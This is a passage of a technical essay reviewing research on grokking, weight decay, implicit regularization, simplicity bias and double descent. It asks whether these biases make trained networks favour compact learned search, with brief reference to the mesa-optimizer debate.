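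It first fitted the training pairs and did badly on the rest. At around 10,000 epochs, its accuracy on the other pairs rose to nearly 100%. Nanda and colleagues worked out how the trained network does the task. It places each number a at the angle 2πka/113 on a circle, for five values of k (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52). Adding two numbers then amounts to adding two angles. The network gets the sine and cosine of the combined angle from products, using identities such as

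cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y.

For every possible answer c, it adds up cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113) over the five values of k. All five cosines equal 1 when c is the right answer and partly cancel when it is wrong.

Several checks support this reading. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the output made the loss much worse, while removing everything else lowered the loss by 70%. The matrix that maps hidden neuron activity to answer scores is a product of two weight matrices and could have rank 113. Its rank is almost exactly 10, with one sine and one cosine for each frequency, as expected from the low-rank derivation. The solution is compact and general, but it isn't search, because the network evaluates a formula and then scores all 113 answers, as any classifier does.

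To follow the change during training, Nanda and colleagues measured how well the network did with only the five frequencies, and how badly it did on the training pairs without them. They found three phases:

- **Memorization, epochs 0 to 1,400.** The training loss falls and the network makes no use of the five frequencies.
- **Circuit formation, epochs 1,400 to 9,400.** Training and test loss hardly move, but the network relies more and more on the five frequencies, and the sum of squared weights falls.
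- **Cleanup, epochs 9,400 to 14,000.** The remains of the memorized solution disappear, the sum of squared weights drops sharply, and so does the test loss.

The general method was therefore in place well before it showed in the test scores. Without weight decay or another form of regularization, the networks never generalized. Dropout at rates of 0.2 and 0.5 also led to generalization in all three runs, but a penalty on the weights' absolute values, which drives individual weights to zero, never did. Nanda and colleagues suspect this is because the trigonometric method has to be spread over many neurons. The penalty may also have been too strong, since the smallest strength they tried was 1.

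### Why decay would prefer the general circuit

Varma, Shah and colleagues offered a reason for the switch in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (2023). They use "circuit" for any mechanism inside the network that turns inputs into scores for the possible answers. Even after a circuit gets every training example right, larger scores lower the loss by raising the probability of the right answers. Larger weights therefore reduce the loss, but weight decay penalizes them. A circuit is more efficient if it produces the same scores with a smaller weight norm, and training with decay shifts the network toward the more efficient circuit.

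Memorizing gets less efficient as the dataset grows, because each new example needs additional weight norm. A general circuit already handles the new examples, so its norm stays the same. Past some number of examples, memorizing therefore needs more norm than the general circuit. For illustration, if storing each example takes 0.5 units of squared norm and the general circuit takes 400, the two are equal at 800 examples.

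| Training examples | Cost of memorizing | Cost of the general circuit | General circuit's share of the scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 200 | 400 | 26% |
| 800 | 400 | 400 | 50% |
| 1,600 | 800 | 400 | 74% |
| 3,200 | 1,600 | 400 | 89% |
| 12,800 | 6,400 | 400 | 98% |

The last column follows from a theorem in the same paper. Let P be the norm a circuit needs for scores of a standard size, and suppose that multiplying the scores by s multiplies the norm by s^(1/κ). For κ below 2, the cheapest mixture gives each circuit a share proportional to

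P^(−2κ/(2 − κ)).

With κ = 1.2, the value in Varma and colleagues' simulation, the exponent is −3. At 3,200 examples, the memorizing circuit needs twice the norm of the general circuit (four times the squared norm), so it gets an eighth of the general circuit's share. If κ is 2 or more, the circuit that needs the smaller norm gets the entire share. In a simple network, κ is the number of layers.

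The decay strength α multiplies both penalties, so it cancels when they are compared, and the crossover should depend on the number of examples, not on α. The number of spare parameters doesn't appear in the calculation either, although a larger network might be able to store each example while adding less to the norm.

### Tests of the efficiency account

Varma and colleagues tested the account on the same addition task. Networks trained on random labels can only memorize, and as the dataset grew, they needed a larger norm to produce the same scores. Networks that used the trigonometric method needed the same norm at every dataset size. Results varied a lot between runs, and some memorizing networks were more efficient than some that generalized.

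Varma and colleagues predicted that a network could unlearn a general method. They took networks that answered every question correctly and trained them further on a small part of the same data. When this subset was below a certain size, accuracy on the other questions fell to almost zero while accuracy on the subset stayed perfect. The threshold was the same for different strengths of decay, and this also held for most of the other tasks they tried. The networks already had a general rule, and nothing in the smaller dataset contradicted it. But with so few answers to store, memorizing them took a smaller weight norm than the rule did, so training replaced the rule with a memorized list. Weight decay therefore favors the general rule only when there are enough examples that memorizing them would take a larger norm.

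Near the crossover, some networks should end up with a mixture. Out of 200 runs on 1,500 to 2,050 examples, at least six finished with clearly partial generalization, one of them with 83% test accuracy. Varma and colleagues concede that treating the crossover as a single critical dataset size is an oversimplification, because the starting point affects which circuits training finds. A new network reached about 70% accuracy with roughly 2,000 examples, while networks that had started from the general solution still reached that accuracy with 800 to 1,000.

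Even if the strength of weight decay doesn't decide which circuit wins, it should affect how long the change takes. *The Geometry of Multi-Task Grokking* (2026) reports training times for transformers that learned modular addition and multiplication together. The transformers generalized after about 13,000 steps with a decay strength α of 1.0, 45,000 with 0.2 and 98,000 with 0.1, and never without decay. Between 0.1 and 0.5, the time was close to inversely proportional to α. *Grokking on the Weight-Decay Clock* (Kim, 2026) derives this kind of relation exactly for linear models. Some changes to the weights don't change any prediction on the training data. The loss has no gradient in those directions, so only decay moves the weights along them, at a rate set by the learning rate times α.

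### Generalization without decay

Networks sometimes generalize late even without weight decay, which Varma and colleagues call the biggest limitation of their account. They suggest that gradient descent has a bias similar to that of weight decay and adds to its effect.

Two papers from 2026 give mixed evidence on whether networks need weight decay to generalize. In *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026), networks learning addition modulo 31 all generalized with α between 0.0001 and 0.003. Without decay, none of five generalized within 15,000 epochs, and at α = 0.01 the networks could no longer fit the training set. In *Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile* (2026), a network with only 12,000 parameters learning addition modulo 10 generalized in 20% of runs without decay, 27% at α = 0.01, 90% at 0.1 and none at 1.0.

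The efficiency account has a harder time explaining a result in *Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking* (2026). A fully connected network trained without weight decay generalized late even though its weight norm rose throughout, so a falling norm cannot have caused the generalization. With much more training, the network stopped generalizing. According to *Detecting overfitting in Neural Networks during long-horizon grokking using Random Matrix Theory* (2026), generalization in such a network had appeared by a million steps and collapsed by ten million, and a decay of 0.01 made the loss of accuracy much smaller.

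*The Lifecycle of the Spectral Edge* (2026) goes further and argues that weight decay drives compression after a network has generalized, not generalization itself. Its evidence is that a network trained on nested brackets lost only 0.009 of its accuracy when training continued without decay. This shows that the network didn't need decay to keep the solution, but decay could still have helped it find the solution.

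### Whether small weights mean a short description

There is one code in which they do. Suppose a sender and a receiver agree to treat the weights as draws from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation σ, rounded to steps of size d. A weight w then takes about

log₂(2.5σ/d) + 0.72 × (w/σ)² bits.

Shrinking a weight from 2σ to σ shortens its code by 2.2 bits. The cross-entropy loss also measures bits, the number needed to send the training answers to someone who has the network. So under this code, minimizing the loss plus a squared penalty of the right strength minimizes the total number of bits needed to send the weights and the answers.

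However, most of that length does not depend on the size of the weights. If d is a sixteenth of σ, every weight takes at least 5.3 bits, even if it is zero. The 227,000 weights of the addition network therefore take at least 1.2 million bits, while a plain table of all the answers takes 87,000. A code like this can't explain why the general rule would be favored over the table. A much shorter message would require rounding the weights more coarsely or leaving some out, and how much of either is possible depends on how sensitive the output is to each weight.

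Barth and von Petersenn (2025), in *Efficient compression of neural networks and datasets*, count nonzero weights instead of measuring their size. They argue that a code favoring some values over others must itself be described, as must the code used for that description, and so on. This regress ends with a code that gives every value on a grid the same number of bits, so the description length is the number of nonzero weights times the bits per weight. The argument slightly overstates the problem, since a bell curve can be described with one or two numbers, but it does identify the larger term in the description length.

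The most direct evidence against equating the two comes from Abudy, Well and colleagues (2025), in *A Minimum Description Length Approach to Regularization in Neural Networks*. They started with small recurrent networks that solved their tasks exactly, meaning that each network's predicted probabilities matched those of the grammar that produced the data. The six tasks included nested brackets, sums and a tiny fragment of English. A genetic algorithm then altered the networks at random and kept the ones that scored best on the loss plus a penalty. To measure description length, they used a code that lists the units and connections and writes every weight as a fraction. In this code, 0.02234 (1117/50,000) is more complex than 0.1 (1/10), even though it is smaller.

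The table gives the results for strings of some number of a's followed by the same number of b's.

| Penalty | Description length (bits) | Sum of squared weights | Test loss above the optimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact network at the start | 139 | 15.00 | 0.0% |
| Description length | 139 | 15.00 | 0.1% |
| Absolute values | 460 | 10.54 | 0.2% |
| Squared weights | 600 | 2.92 | 11.4% |
| None, apart from a cap on length | 430 | 110.80 | 13.0% |

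The squared penalty cut the sum of squares by four fifths, but the network's description became more than four times as long and its predictions got worse. Across the six tasks, networks selected with the squared penalty had test losses 1.4% to 21.3% above the optimum. With the description-length penalty, the gap was at most 2.0%, and three of the exact networks shrank to between 44% and 57% of their original length.

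Part of this result comes from letting the algorithm add new units. When it could change only the weights, the squared penalty left the a's-and-b's network 0.1% above the optimum, though the gap was 11% for brackets of two kinds and 39% for the English fragment. Abudy and colleagues also trained three of the exact networks by gradient descent with a penalty strength of 1. The predictions again got slightly worse. The description of the a's-and-b's network grew from 274 bits to 5,610 with the squared penalty, but also to 5,524 with no penalty. Almost any gradient step turns a simple fraction into one with many digits, so a code that counts digits will make every network trained this way look complex. In larger networks those digits seem to matter little, since Allen-Zhu and Li rounded weights to 8 bits without losing any stored facts.

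Jacot makes the best theoretical case that some measure of weight size tracks complexity. He studied residual networks, in which each layer adds its output to its input. His basic measure, R, multiplies the size of each weight by how much the network's output changes when that weight changes, then sums the results. If one deletes connections at random, keeping the influential ones more often, and rescales those that remain, the typical error with K connections left is about R/√K. A network with R = 10 needs around 10,000 connections for an error of 0.1, however many it started with. This argument is approximate, and Jacot's proofs use a more complicated measure of the same type.

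Jacot proves that a network with a low value of this measure can be turned into a small circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates, and that a small circuit can be turned into a network with a low value. Because the two bounds differ, minimizing the measure guarantees only a circuit of at most the square of the smallest possible size, ignoring smaller factors. If 1,000 gates were enough, it might find a circuit with a million. The theory covers functions whose circuits grow faster than 1/ε² as the allowed error ε shrinks. Jacot estimates from published scaling results that the exponent for language modeling is about 18, far above the threshold of 2.

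This partly supports Bushnaq's suggestion that small weights and short descriptions might be nearly equivalent. Jacot's measure adds up absolute values weighted by their effect, while weight decay adds up plain squares, and he leaves to future work the task of showing that gradient descent can minimize such a measure. More important for learned search, a short program can need a large circuit. A loop that runs a million times is one short piece of code but a million pieces of circuit. Jacot says that the smallest circuit is a poor substitute for the shortest program when the program's running time is much longer than its description. This is clearly true of Dijkstra's algorithm on a large map, and of most other forms of search.

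### Weight decay in language models

In language models that see each passage about once, weight decay seems to help the model fit its training data rather than prevent overfitting. D'Angelo and colleagues trained GPT-2 models with 124 million parameters on about 3.3 billion tokens of web text. Even without decay, the models did as well on new text as on their training text, so there was no overfitting to prevent. Models trained with a decay of 0.1 or 0.3 still ended with a lower training loss than those trained without it.

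Their explanation is that smaller weights make each update proportionally larger. To check it, they trained a model without decay and adjusted its learning rate at every step so that the ratio of the learning rate to the weight norm matched the runs with decay. Its loss followed the same course as in those runs throughout training. Decay also helped in bfloat16, the low-precision number format developers usually train in. With longer passages and a learning rate of 0.001, all three runs without decay broke down late in training, while decay kept training stable.

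They also doubt that the norm itself matters in image recognition, where networks train on the same pictures many times. Some of their networks ended with the same norm and training loss but different test errors, depending on the learning rate earlier in training. They propose that decay keeps the training loss from falling too close to zero, so the random variation between batches stays large enough to push the network toward solutions less sensitive to changes in the weights. If so, a squared penalty can improve generalization for reasons other than reducing the sum of squares.

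The effect of weight decay depends on whether the training text is repeated. *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025) compares billion-parameter models trained with and without decay. In one pass over 96 billion tokens, decay did not help, and the models learned faster without it. In 96 passes over 1 billion tokens, even diffusion models, which tolerate repetition unusually well, ended with better results when trained with decay.

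When training text is repeated, the best weight decay is far above the usual 0.1. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) puts it at 1.6 for a model with 300 million parameters and 16 passes over the text, and at 3.2 for one with 1.4 billion parameters and 8 passes. With too little decay, the larger model could look worse than the smaller one. In *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026) estimate how much extra loss repetition causes and find that a decay of 1.0 cuts the overfitting coefficient by about 70%. So a stronger penalty helps when a language model has parameters to spare relative to its text, but the developer has to set it.

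The studies disagree about which models need the most weight decay. *Pre-training under infinite compute* reports that the more overparameterized model needed stronger decay, while *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) reports that repeating data increased the best weight decay most for small models, up to 1.6 for one with 30 million parameters. The second study compares models at the same number of tokens per parameter, so its larger models did not have more parameters relative to their text. This alone may explain the difference.

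## Implicit regularization and the simplicity of large networks

Networks often generalize without weight decay or any other added penalty. Varma and colleagues explain generalization through weight decay, so for these cases they had to assume that gradient descent has a similar bias of its own. Implicit regularization is a preference among equally well-fitting solutions that comes from the architecture, the starting weights or the optimizer. If it favors short descriptions, a network will tend to compress even when it has enough parameters to store a lookup table. Part of this preference comes from the path gradient descent takes, and part arises because some functions correspond to many more weight settings than others.

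### The path of gradient descent

The equation w₁ + 2w₂ = 5 has infinitely many solutions, including (5, 0), (3, 1) and (1, 2). Suppose a model has these two weights and a single training example, and the loss is half the squared error, (w₁ + 2w₂ − 5)²/2. The gradient is

(w₁ + 2w₂ − 5) × (1, 2),

which lies along the direction (1, 2) whatever the weights are. Gradient descent from (0, 0) can therefore only move along the line through the origin in that direction, and this line meets the solutions at (1, 2). The sum of squares there is 5, compared with 10 at (3, 1) and 25 at (5, 0). No solution has a smaller sum, because the line of solutions runs at right angles to (1, 2). Gradient descent has found the minimum-norm solution although nothing in the loss penalizes large weights.

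The same happens with many examples and many weights. Every gradient is a weighted sum of the training inputs, so weights that start at zero remain a weighted sum of the inputs, and the only solution of that form is the one with the smallest norm. This result holds for linear models with squared error, and it depends on the starting point and the optimizer. From (4, 0), gradient descent ends at (4.2, 0.4), where the sum of squares is 17.8. A rule that uses only the sign of each gradient, which is how D'Angelo and colleagues approximate Adam, goes from zero to (1.67, 1.67), where the sum of squares is 5.6.

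With w₁ alone, the only solution is 5, which has a squared norm of 25. Adding w₂ lowers the minimum squared norm to 5, and adding a third weight, also with a coefficient of 2, lowers it to about 2.8. Adding weights can never raise the minimum, because the new weights can be set to zero. If a small norm counts as simplicity, larger models have simpler solutions available. But a smaller norm does not guarantee a shorter description, since (1, 2) has a smaller norm than (5, 0) but more nonzero weights.

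### Margins and low rank

Gradient descent has a similar bias in classification. Suppose a linear model predicts each input's class from the sign of a score, and some flat boundary separates the two classes without error. Under the usual logistic loss, a correctly classified example with a score of size m adds about e⁻ᵐ to the loss when m is large. Once every example is classified correctly, doubling the weights doubles every score and lowers the loss, so the weights grow forever and only their direction converges.

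As the weights grow, the examples closest to the boundary dominate the gradient. An example with a score of 10 counts about 22,000 times as much as one with a score of 20. The direction of the weights converges to that of the maximum-margin boundary, which leaves the greatest distance to the nearest training example. This boundary also has the smallest sum of squared weights among those that give every example a score of at least 1 on the correct side. The theorem requires separable data, a loss with this exponential tail and a small enough learning rate. The starting point doesn't matter, but convergence is very slow because the error shrinks only with the logarithm of the number of steps.

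When a model multiplies two matrices, gradient descent also tends toward low rank, even without the weight decay that produced low rank in the addition network. Take one singular value s of the product, made of two equal factors, and let T be the value that fits the data. With a small learning rate, s grows at the rate

2s(T − s).

In a single matrix, the rate would be T − s. The extra factor of s makes singular values close to zero grow slowly at first, and those with large targets speed up much earlier than the rest. For example, if two singular values start at 0.0001 with targets of 3 and 1, then at time 3 the first has reached 2.999 and the second only 0.04, so the product is almost a rank-one matrix. In a single matrix, both would have covered 95% of the distance to their targets.

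If the data include only some of the matrix's entries, a low-rank matrix may fit them all before the remaining singular values have grown. The error is then zero, so those singular values stay small. This requires very small initial weights. It also assumes that the singular values grow independently, which may not be true when entries are missing, and proofs for that case cover only special kinds of data.

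### What random weights compute

Even before training, a network with random weights is more likely to compute some functions than others. The parameter-function map takes each setting of the weights to the function the network computes, and some functions have many more settings than others. For example, suppose a single neuron has two inputs, each 0 or 1, and outputs 1 if b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ is positive and 0 otherwise. If we draw b, w₁ and w₂ from the same bell curve centered on zero, the neuron outputs 1 for every input in 27.7% of draws and 0 for every input in another 27.7%. The other twelve functions it can compute have an average probability of 3.7% each.

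Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, measured this bias in a network with seven yes-or-no inputs, two hidden layers of 40 neurons and one yes-or-no output. Seven inputs have 128 combinations, so there are 2¹²⁸ possible functions, and the network can compute nearly all of them. Its roughly 2,000 weights are more than enough to store the 128-bit table that defines any one function.

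They drew up to ten billion random settings and counted how often each function appeared. The r-th most frequent function had a probability of about 1/(89r). If this holds for the whole ranking, the probabilities span some 39 orders of magnitude. With ten billion draws, only about the top ten orders of magnitude can be observed, so the probabilities below that are extrapolated.

To measure complexity, they wrote each function's 128 outputs as a string and used a Lempel-Ziv measure, which roughly counts the distinct patterns in the string. The functions that appeared frequently all had low complexity. A function's probability also correlated with the size of its smallest logical expression. When a convolutional network with random weights labeled 1,000 photographs, the labelings with high probability also scored low on a measure of complexity.

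### A bound on common functions

Valle Pérez and colleagues expected this pattern because of a general bound on maps from inputs to outputs. If K(f) approximates the length of the shortest program for the function f, then its probability satisfies

P(f) ≤ 2^(−aK(f) + b),

where a and b depend on the map but not on f. The reasoning comes from coding. At most 1,024 functions can have a probability of 1/1,024 or more, so a 10-bit label is enough to pick out any one of them. A program that contains a description of the network and this label can reconstruct the function. A function that appears often must therefore have a short description, apart from the cost of describing the network.

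The bound allows a simple function to be rare. Valle Pérez and colleagues acknowledge that it also doesn't prove that any bias exists, since a map that made all 2¹²⁸ functions equally likely would satisfy it. Joe Carlsmith (2023), in *Scheming AIs*, worried that the bound might be nearly trivial, because for any distribution one can build a code that gives the likely functions short labels, and then call those functions simple.

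The bound is informative when the map is easy to describe. A map built to favor one complicated function would have to contain a description of that function, and an ordinary architecture with random weights does not. But even a brief description of the seven-input network takes more than 128 bits, so the bound, taken strictly, rules out nothing in this experiment. The evidence comes from the counts. Carlsmith also found the Lempel-Ziv results more substantial than the theorem.

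Valle Pérez and colleagues expect that once a network can compute practically every function, adding parameters will change each function's probability very little, because that probability depends, to a first approximation, on the function's complexity. This is their most important prediction for the objection from spare parameters, since it implies that surplus parameters would neither weaken nor strengthen the bias toward simple functions.

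### How strong the bias has to be

A bias toward simple functions helps only if it offsets the greater number of complex ones. The number of functions with complexity K grows roughly as 2ᴷ. If each function's probability falls as 2⁻ᴷ, the two effects cancel, and a random network is about equally likely to compute a function of any complexity. If the probability falls only as 2^(−0.9K), functions with a complexity of 110 bits are together 1,024 times as likely as those with a complexity of 10 bits.

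In *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025) tested this by varying the strength of the bias. They used ten-layer networks with the same seven inputs and tanh neurons, whose output levels off for large positive or negative input. Larger random starting weights weaken the bias in these networks. When the weights had a standard deviation of 1, random networks were almost equally likely to produce a function at each level of complexity, as in the case where the effects cancel. With a standard deviation of 8, the simplest functions were still about 10²⁵ times as likely as the average function, but complex functions were so numerous that random networks nearly always produced one.

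They then trained both kinds of network on 64 of the 128 inputs until they made no errors, and tested them on the other 64. About 1.8 × 10¹⁹ functions fit any such training set, and a learner that picks among them at random scores no better than chance. The networks with the strong bias did much better than those with the weak bias on simple target functions, but both did badly on very complex ones.

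In another test, Mingard and colleagues imitated a limit on capacity by discarding every trained network whose function exceeded a chosen complexity. Raising the limit above the target's complexity made the random learner steadily worse, because a higher limit allowed more wrong functions that fit the data. The strongly biased network generalized about as well without the limit as with it, because it could express complex functions but seldom learned them. This is good evidence that a network can favor simple functions even when it has the capacity for complex ones, at least for functions of seven bits.

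The strength of the bias toward simple functions depends on the architecture and, in some networks, on the size of the starting weights. In ReLU networks, whose neurons output zero for any negative input, the size of the starting weights made almost no difference. In tanh networks trained on handwritten digits and small photographs, larger starting weights and more layers both led to worse results on new images. Having many parameters therefore does not guarantee a preference for simple functions.

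### Generalization without gradient descent

If most of the preference for simple functions is in the parameter-function map, then other ways of finding weights that fit the data should generalize too. The simplest test is to draw random weights until they fit the training data. Chiang and colleagues did this, and *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (Wilson, 2025) reports that the resulting networks could generalize about as well as networks trained by stochastic gradient descent. Guessing uses no optimizer, so an optimizer cannot explain why these networks generalize. But guessing is practical only for tiny training sets. If each example with a yes-or-no label halves the chance that a guess fits, 20 examples require about a million guesses, although the bias toward simple functions makes simple labels easier to fit.

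Mingard and colleagues compared the two kinds of search through weight space by calculation. For each level of complexity, they multiplied the probability that random weights produce a function of that complexity by the probability that such a function fits the training set. A function that is wrong on 10% of inputs, for example, has about a 1 in 850 chance of fitting 64 random examples. The product predicted the complexity of the functions that gradient descent found from 1,000 starting points, for targets of different complexity and both strengths of bias. Gradient descent seems to have found functions roughly in proportion to how many weight settings produce them.

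The optimizer still matters. Mingard and colleagues distinguish why large networks generalize at all from why some do better than others. They think the optimizer's biases probably account for much of the recent progress in large language models. Learned search would matter most in those models, and the evidence from random weights is weakest there.

### Simple for a network

Mingard's thesis, *Generalisation & Optimisation in Neural Networks* (2025), gives the clearest picture of what "simple" can mean inside a network. It studies networks with discrete weights that correspond one to one with logical formulas of a standard form, such as "(A and not B) or (C and D)". The length of the shortest formula for a function corresponds to the smallest weight norm with which the network can compute it. Random weights are exponentially more likely to compute functions with short formulas, and weight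 decay strengthens this bias. In these networks, small weights therefore mean a short description, as Bushnaq suggested.

The description, however, is a list of rules. Each "and" clause gives the answer for one class of inputs, which makes it a heuristic. Shorter formulas have fewer, broader rules. The bias makes such a network merge rules where it can, but this code can express only rules.

Parity shows how far this code can differ from a programming language. The parity of seven bits is 1 if an odd number of them are 1. A program can compute it with a short loop that flips its answer each time it reads a 1. The formula needs 64 clauses of seven terms each, because changing any single bit changes the answer, so no two cases can share a clause. This makes parity about as complex as possible as a list of rules, and Mingard treats it as a special case on which the networks generalize badly.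 Dijkstra's algorithm can also be written as a short program because it uses a loop.

### Double descent

Making a network larger can improve its performance on new data even when it is already large enough to fit the training set perfectly. In the textbook account, test error falls with model size and then rises as the model starts to fit noise. In double descent, test error peaks near the interpolation threshold, the smallest size at which the model can reach zero training error, and then falls again as the model grows.

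In *Deep Double Descent*, Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues (2019) found this in convolutional networks, residual networks and transformers. For image recognition, they varied the number of channels per layer, going past the 64 used in a standard 18-layer residual network. In many runs they also made 5% to 20% of the training labels wrong. They trained for far longer than usual, up to 4,000 passes over the data with Adam or 500,000 steps with stochastic gradient descent, and by default used no weight decay or dropout. Anything that made the training set harder to fit, such as more wrong labels or more examples, moved the peak toward larger models.

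To cover all these cases, they define the effective complexity of a training procedure as the largest number of examples on which it reaches close to zero training error, with 10% as their working cutoff. Test error peaks when this number is about equal to the number of training examples. Longer training raises the effective complexity, so a large network's test error can fall, rise and fall again in a single run as it passes through the peak. More data can even make results worse. Some translation models did worse with 18,000 sentence pairs than with 4,000, because the larger dataset put them at the peak.

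The peak was strongest with wrong labels. Without them, networks trained on the ten classes of CIFAR-10 usually showed only a plateau, but networks trained on the 100 classes of CIFAR-100 or on translation still showed a peak.

A small linear example shows how a peak can arise. Suppose the true rule is w₁ = w₂ = 1, and the training data are

w₁ + w₂ = 2
w₁ + 1.1w₂ = 2.6.

The second target should be 2.1, but it contains an error of 0.5. With two weights, the only solution is (−4, 6). For a new input (2, 1), this solution predicts −2, while the right answer is 3. Suppose we add a third weight, attached to a feature that is 1 for the second example and 0 elsewhere. The minimum-norm solution is then about (0.98, 1.02, 0.50), which predicts 2.98 for the new input. The sum of the squared weights falls from 52 to 2.2.

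Nakkiran and colleagues have a similar intuition about deep networks. At the threshold, practically only one model fits the data, and forcing it to fit the noise ruins it. A larger network can fit the noise and still perform well elsewhere. In the linear example, the third weight does this by storing a correction for one training example alongside a rule that is almost right. The larger model has a smaller norm and predicts better, but it is a rule plus an exception, which takes longer to write down than the rule alone.

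### Are larger models simpler?

Evan Hubinger, the first author of the 2019 paper on mesa-optimizers, saw double descent as support for its argument. In *Understanding "Deep Double Descent"* (Hubinger, 2019), he wrote that the simplicity biases behind the effect also favor mesa-optimizers. In a follow-up, Hubinger (2019), in *Inductive biases stick around*, answered the worry that simplicity would stop mattering as models grew. His argument was:

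1. Past the interpolation threshold, larger models generalize better than smaller ones, although both fit the training data perfectly.
2. The data cannot account for the difference, so it must come from the biases of training.
3. These biases are approximately a preference for simplicity.
4. So larger models with zero training error are simpler than smaller ones.

Weights contain a lot of noise, and he expected the "essential complexity" left without it to be lower in a larger model. He did not mean that the larger model's weights take fewer bits to write down. If he is right, overparameterization strengthens the argument for learned search.

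In the comments on Hubinger's post, samsamoa objected that double descent appears only if one trains far longer than necessary. Developers usually stop when performance on held-out data stops improving, and then larger models do better across the whole range of sizes. Nakkiran and colleagues likewise found that stopping at the best time often removes the peak, with at least one exception, residual networks on CIFAR-100 without wrong labels. Hubinger accepted that early stopping would remove the peak, but took double descent to show that larger models also have better biases. Samsamoa thought that the improvement with size is gradual, and that it occurs both because larger models can represent more functions and because their biases are better. That may be so, but without the second descent the evidence for better biases is much weaker, because a larger model that has not reached zero training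 error may do better just by fitting the training data better.

Hubinger limited the claim to models with zero training error, and said that below that point larger models can certainly be more complex. Rohin Shah expected powerful AI systems to be severely underparameterized, which would make the claim irrelevant to them. Language models trained for one pass over trillions of tokens support his expectation so far. Shah added that the case for mesa-optimizers shouldn't need double descent anyway, since humans are also underparameterized and still count as mesa-optimizers. He also doubted the inference, because he thought larger models were plainly more complex, and concluded instead that something odd was going on in double descent.

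John Maxwell disputed the third step. People who call a network's function simple may mean that it is smooth, so that small changes in the input change the output only a little, or that it has a short description. A tall square wave has a short description but is not smooth, while a random walk is smooth but takes a long description. He argued that penalizing squared weights makes a function smoother without shortening its description, and that rounding the weights shortens the description without making the function smoother. Even if training did favor compressible functions, it might not find mesa-optimizers. Mesa-optimizers and the functions that training finds could both be compressible without overlapping, just as cats and dogs are separate groups of mammals.

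This is the strongest objection to the argument for search. In the linear example, the larger model is simpler as measured by its norm but has a longer description. The experiments with random weights partly address the objection because they measure description length, but the bias they found did not depend on network size. So the evidence that large networks have a bias toward short descriptions and the evidence that the bias grows with size are based on different measures of simplicity.

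Carlsmith also distinguishes two kinds of simplicity, one measured by the length of an algorithm rewritten in a programming language and the other by the number of parameters the network uses to implement it. He considers the second more relevant to training, because an algorithm that uses fewer parameters leaves more for other tasks that lower the loss. This reason to compress applies even if training error is not zero, but it weakens when the network has more parameters than it needs.

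### One network or an average of many

Another commenter, FactorialCode, asked whether double descent would occur if one averaged the predictions of all plausible weight settings, as Bayesian statistics recommends, instead of using the single setting that training finds. Cheng and Spiegel (2026), in *Understanding Double Descent through Universal Compression*, tried this with small convolutional networks of different widths. They approximated the average by adding random noise to each step of gradient descent, so that the weights kept moving among settings that fit the data and were plausible under a Gaussian prior. They then averaged the predictions from ten points along each of eight runs.

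With 20% random labels, ordinary training produced the usual peak in test loss, while the averaged predictions showed no pronounced peak. The contrast was greatest when all the labels were random. The best possible prediction is then 10% for each of ten classes, which gives a loss of 2.303. At a width of 14, near the peak, single networks had an average loss of 8.659 because they were confident and wrong, while the averaged predictions had a loss of 2.303. Longer runs and smaller steps changed the loss of the averaged predictions by at most 0.019, but Cheng and Spiegel have not established that the noisy runs had converged to the true Bayesian average.

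A plain average of separately trained networks also reduced the peak in classification error. With 20% random labels, averaging 32 or more networks removed the peak, and with entirely random labels, averaging 16 made it smaller.

These results suggest that much of the peak comes from using a single setting of the weights. If so, part of the second descent is a fall in the error caused by that choice, which makes the descent weaker evidence that larger networks have found simpler functions. Hubinger suspected that Bayesian learners would also show double descent, but he had in mind a learner that picks the single most probable hypothesis from a growing set. The experiment averaged over hypotheses instead, so it doesn't refute him.

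### Soft preferences and compressed size

Wilson argues that none of this requires a new theory. A model can be capable of representing almost anything and still be biased toward simple solutions, which he calls a soft inductive bias. His example is a polynomial with terms up to x¹⁵ and a penalty that grows with the power of x. On data that lie along a straight line, the fitted polynomial is a straight line, because the higher terms would increase the penalty without improving the fit. On more complicated data, it uses as many terms as it needs. In his tests, this polynomial did at least as well as both a quadratic and an unpenalized polynomial of the same size, for every target and amount of data he tried.

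A long-established bound shows why such a preference can be enough. Assign every hypothesis h a prior probability P(h) before seeing the data. With probability at least 1 − δ over the choice of n independent training examples, every hypothesis satisfies

error on new data ≤ training error + √[(ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/δ)) / 2n].

If P(h) is higher for hypotheses with shorter descriptions, then ln(1/P(h)) is at most about 0.69 times the size in bits of the compressed model, plus a small correction. The number of parameters does not appear in this bound. One can train a network with any optimizer, compress it, and compute the bound from the size of the compressed file.

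If a network makes no errors on the 50,000 training pictures of CIFAR-10 and compresses to 4,000 bits, the bound guarantees with 95% confidence that its error on new pictures is at most 17%. At 16,000 bits the limit is 33%. A network that has memorized random labels cannot compress below the 166,000 bits the labels contain, so the bound exceeds 100% and guarantees nothing. The bound therefore separates the networks that Zhang and colleagues trained on true labels from the ones they trained on random labels, provided the networks trained on true labels can be compressed far enough. Wilson cites a guarantee of at most 16.6% error on CIFAR-10 for a network with millions of parameters.

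Researchers have extended such bounds to language models, where successive tokens are not independent and the loss on a token has no upper limit. The guarantees are informative even for models with billions of parameters, partly because n now counts tokens, which allows a model to have a very long description. In the simple formula, a file of 10 billion bits would make the bound useless with 50,000 examples, but with 10 trillion independent examples it would add less than 2% of the range of the loss.

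The recent bounds become tighter as models get larger. Wilson's explanation is that a larger model, once trained, can often be stored in less memory than a smaller one. In support, he also cites findings that the data determine fewer directions in the weight space of larger networks after training, and that larger language models tend more strongly to generate sequences with short descriptions. Together, these findings are better evidence for Hubinger's claim than double descent is, because they include compressed size and extend to language models that are not overparameterized. Wilson calls the reason for the trend an open question. He mainly suggests that solutions that tolerate changes to the weights take up a growing share of weight space as parameters are added.

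That suggestion goes beyond what Mingard and colleagues found. In their seven-input system, trained networks matched calculations for infinitely wide ones, so size was not an important factor in whether networks generalize at all. They allow that width may affect how well a network generalizes, which is what Wilson's trend concerns.

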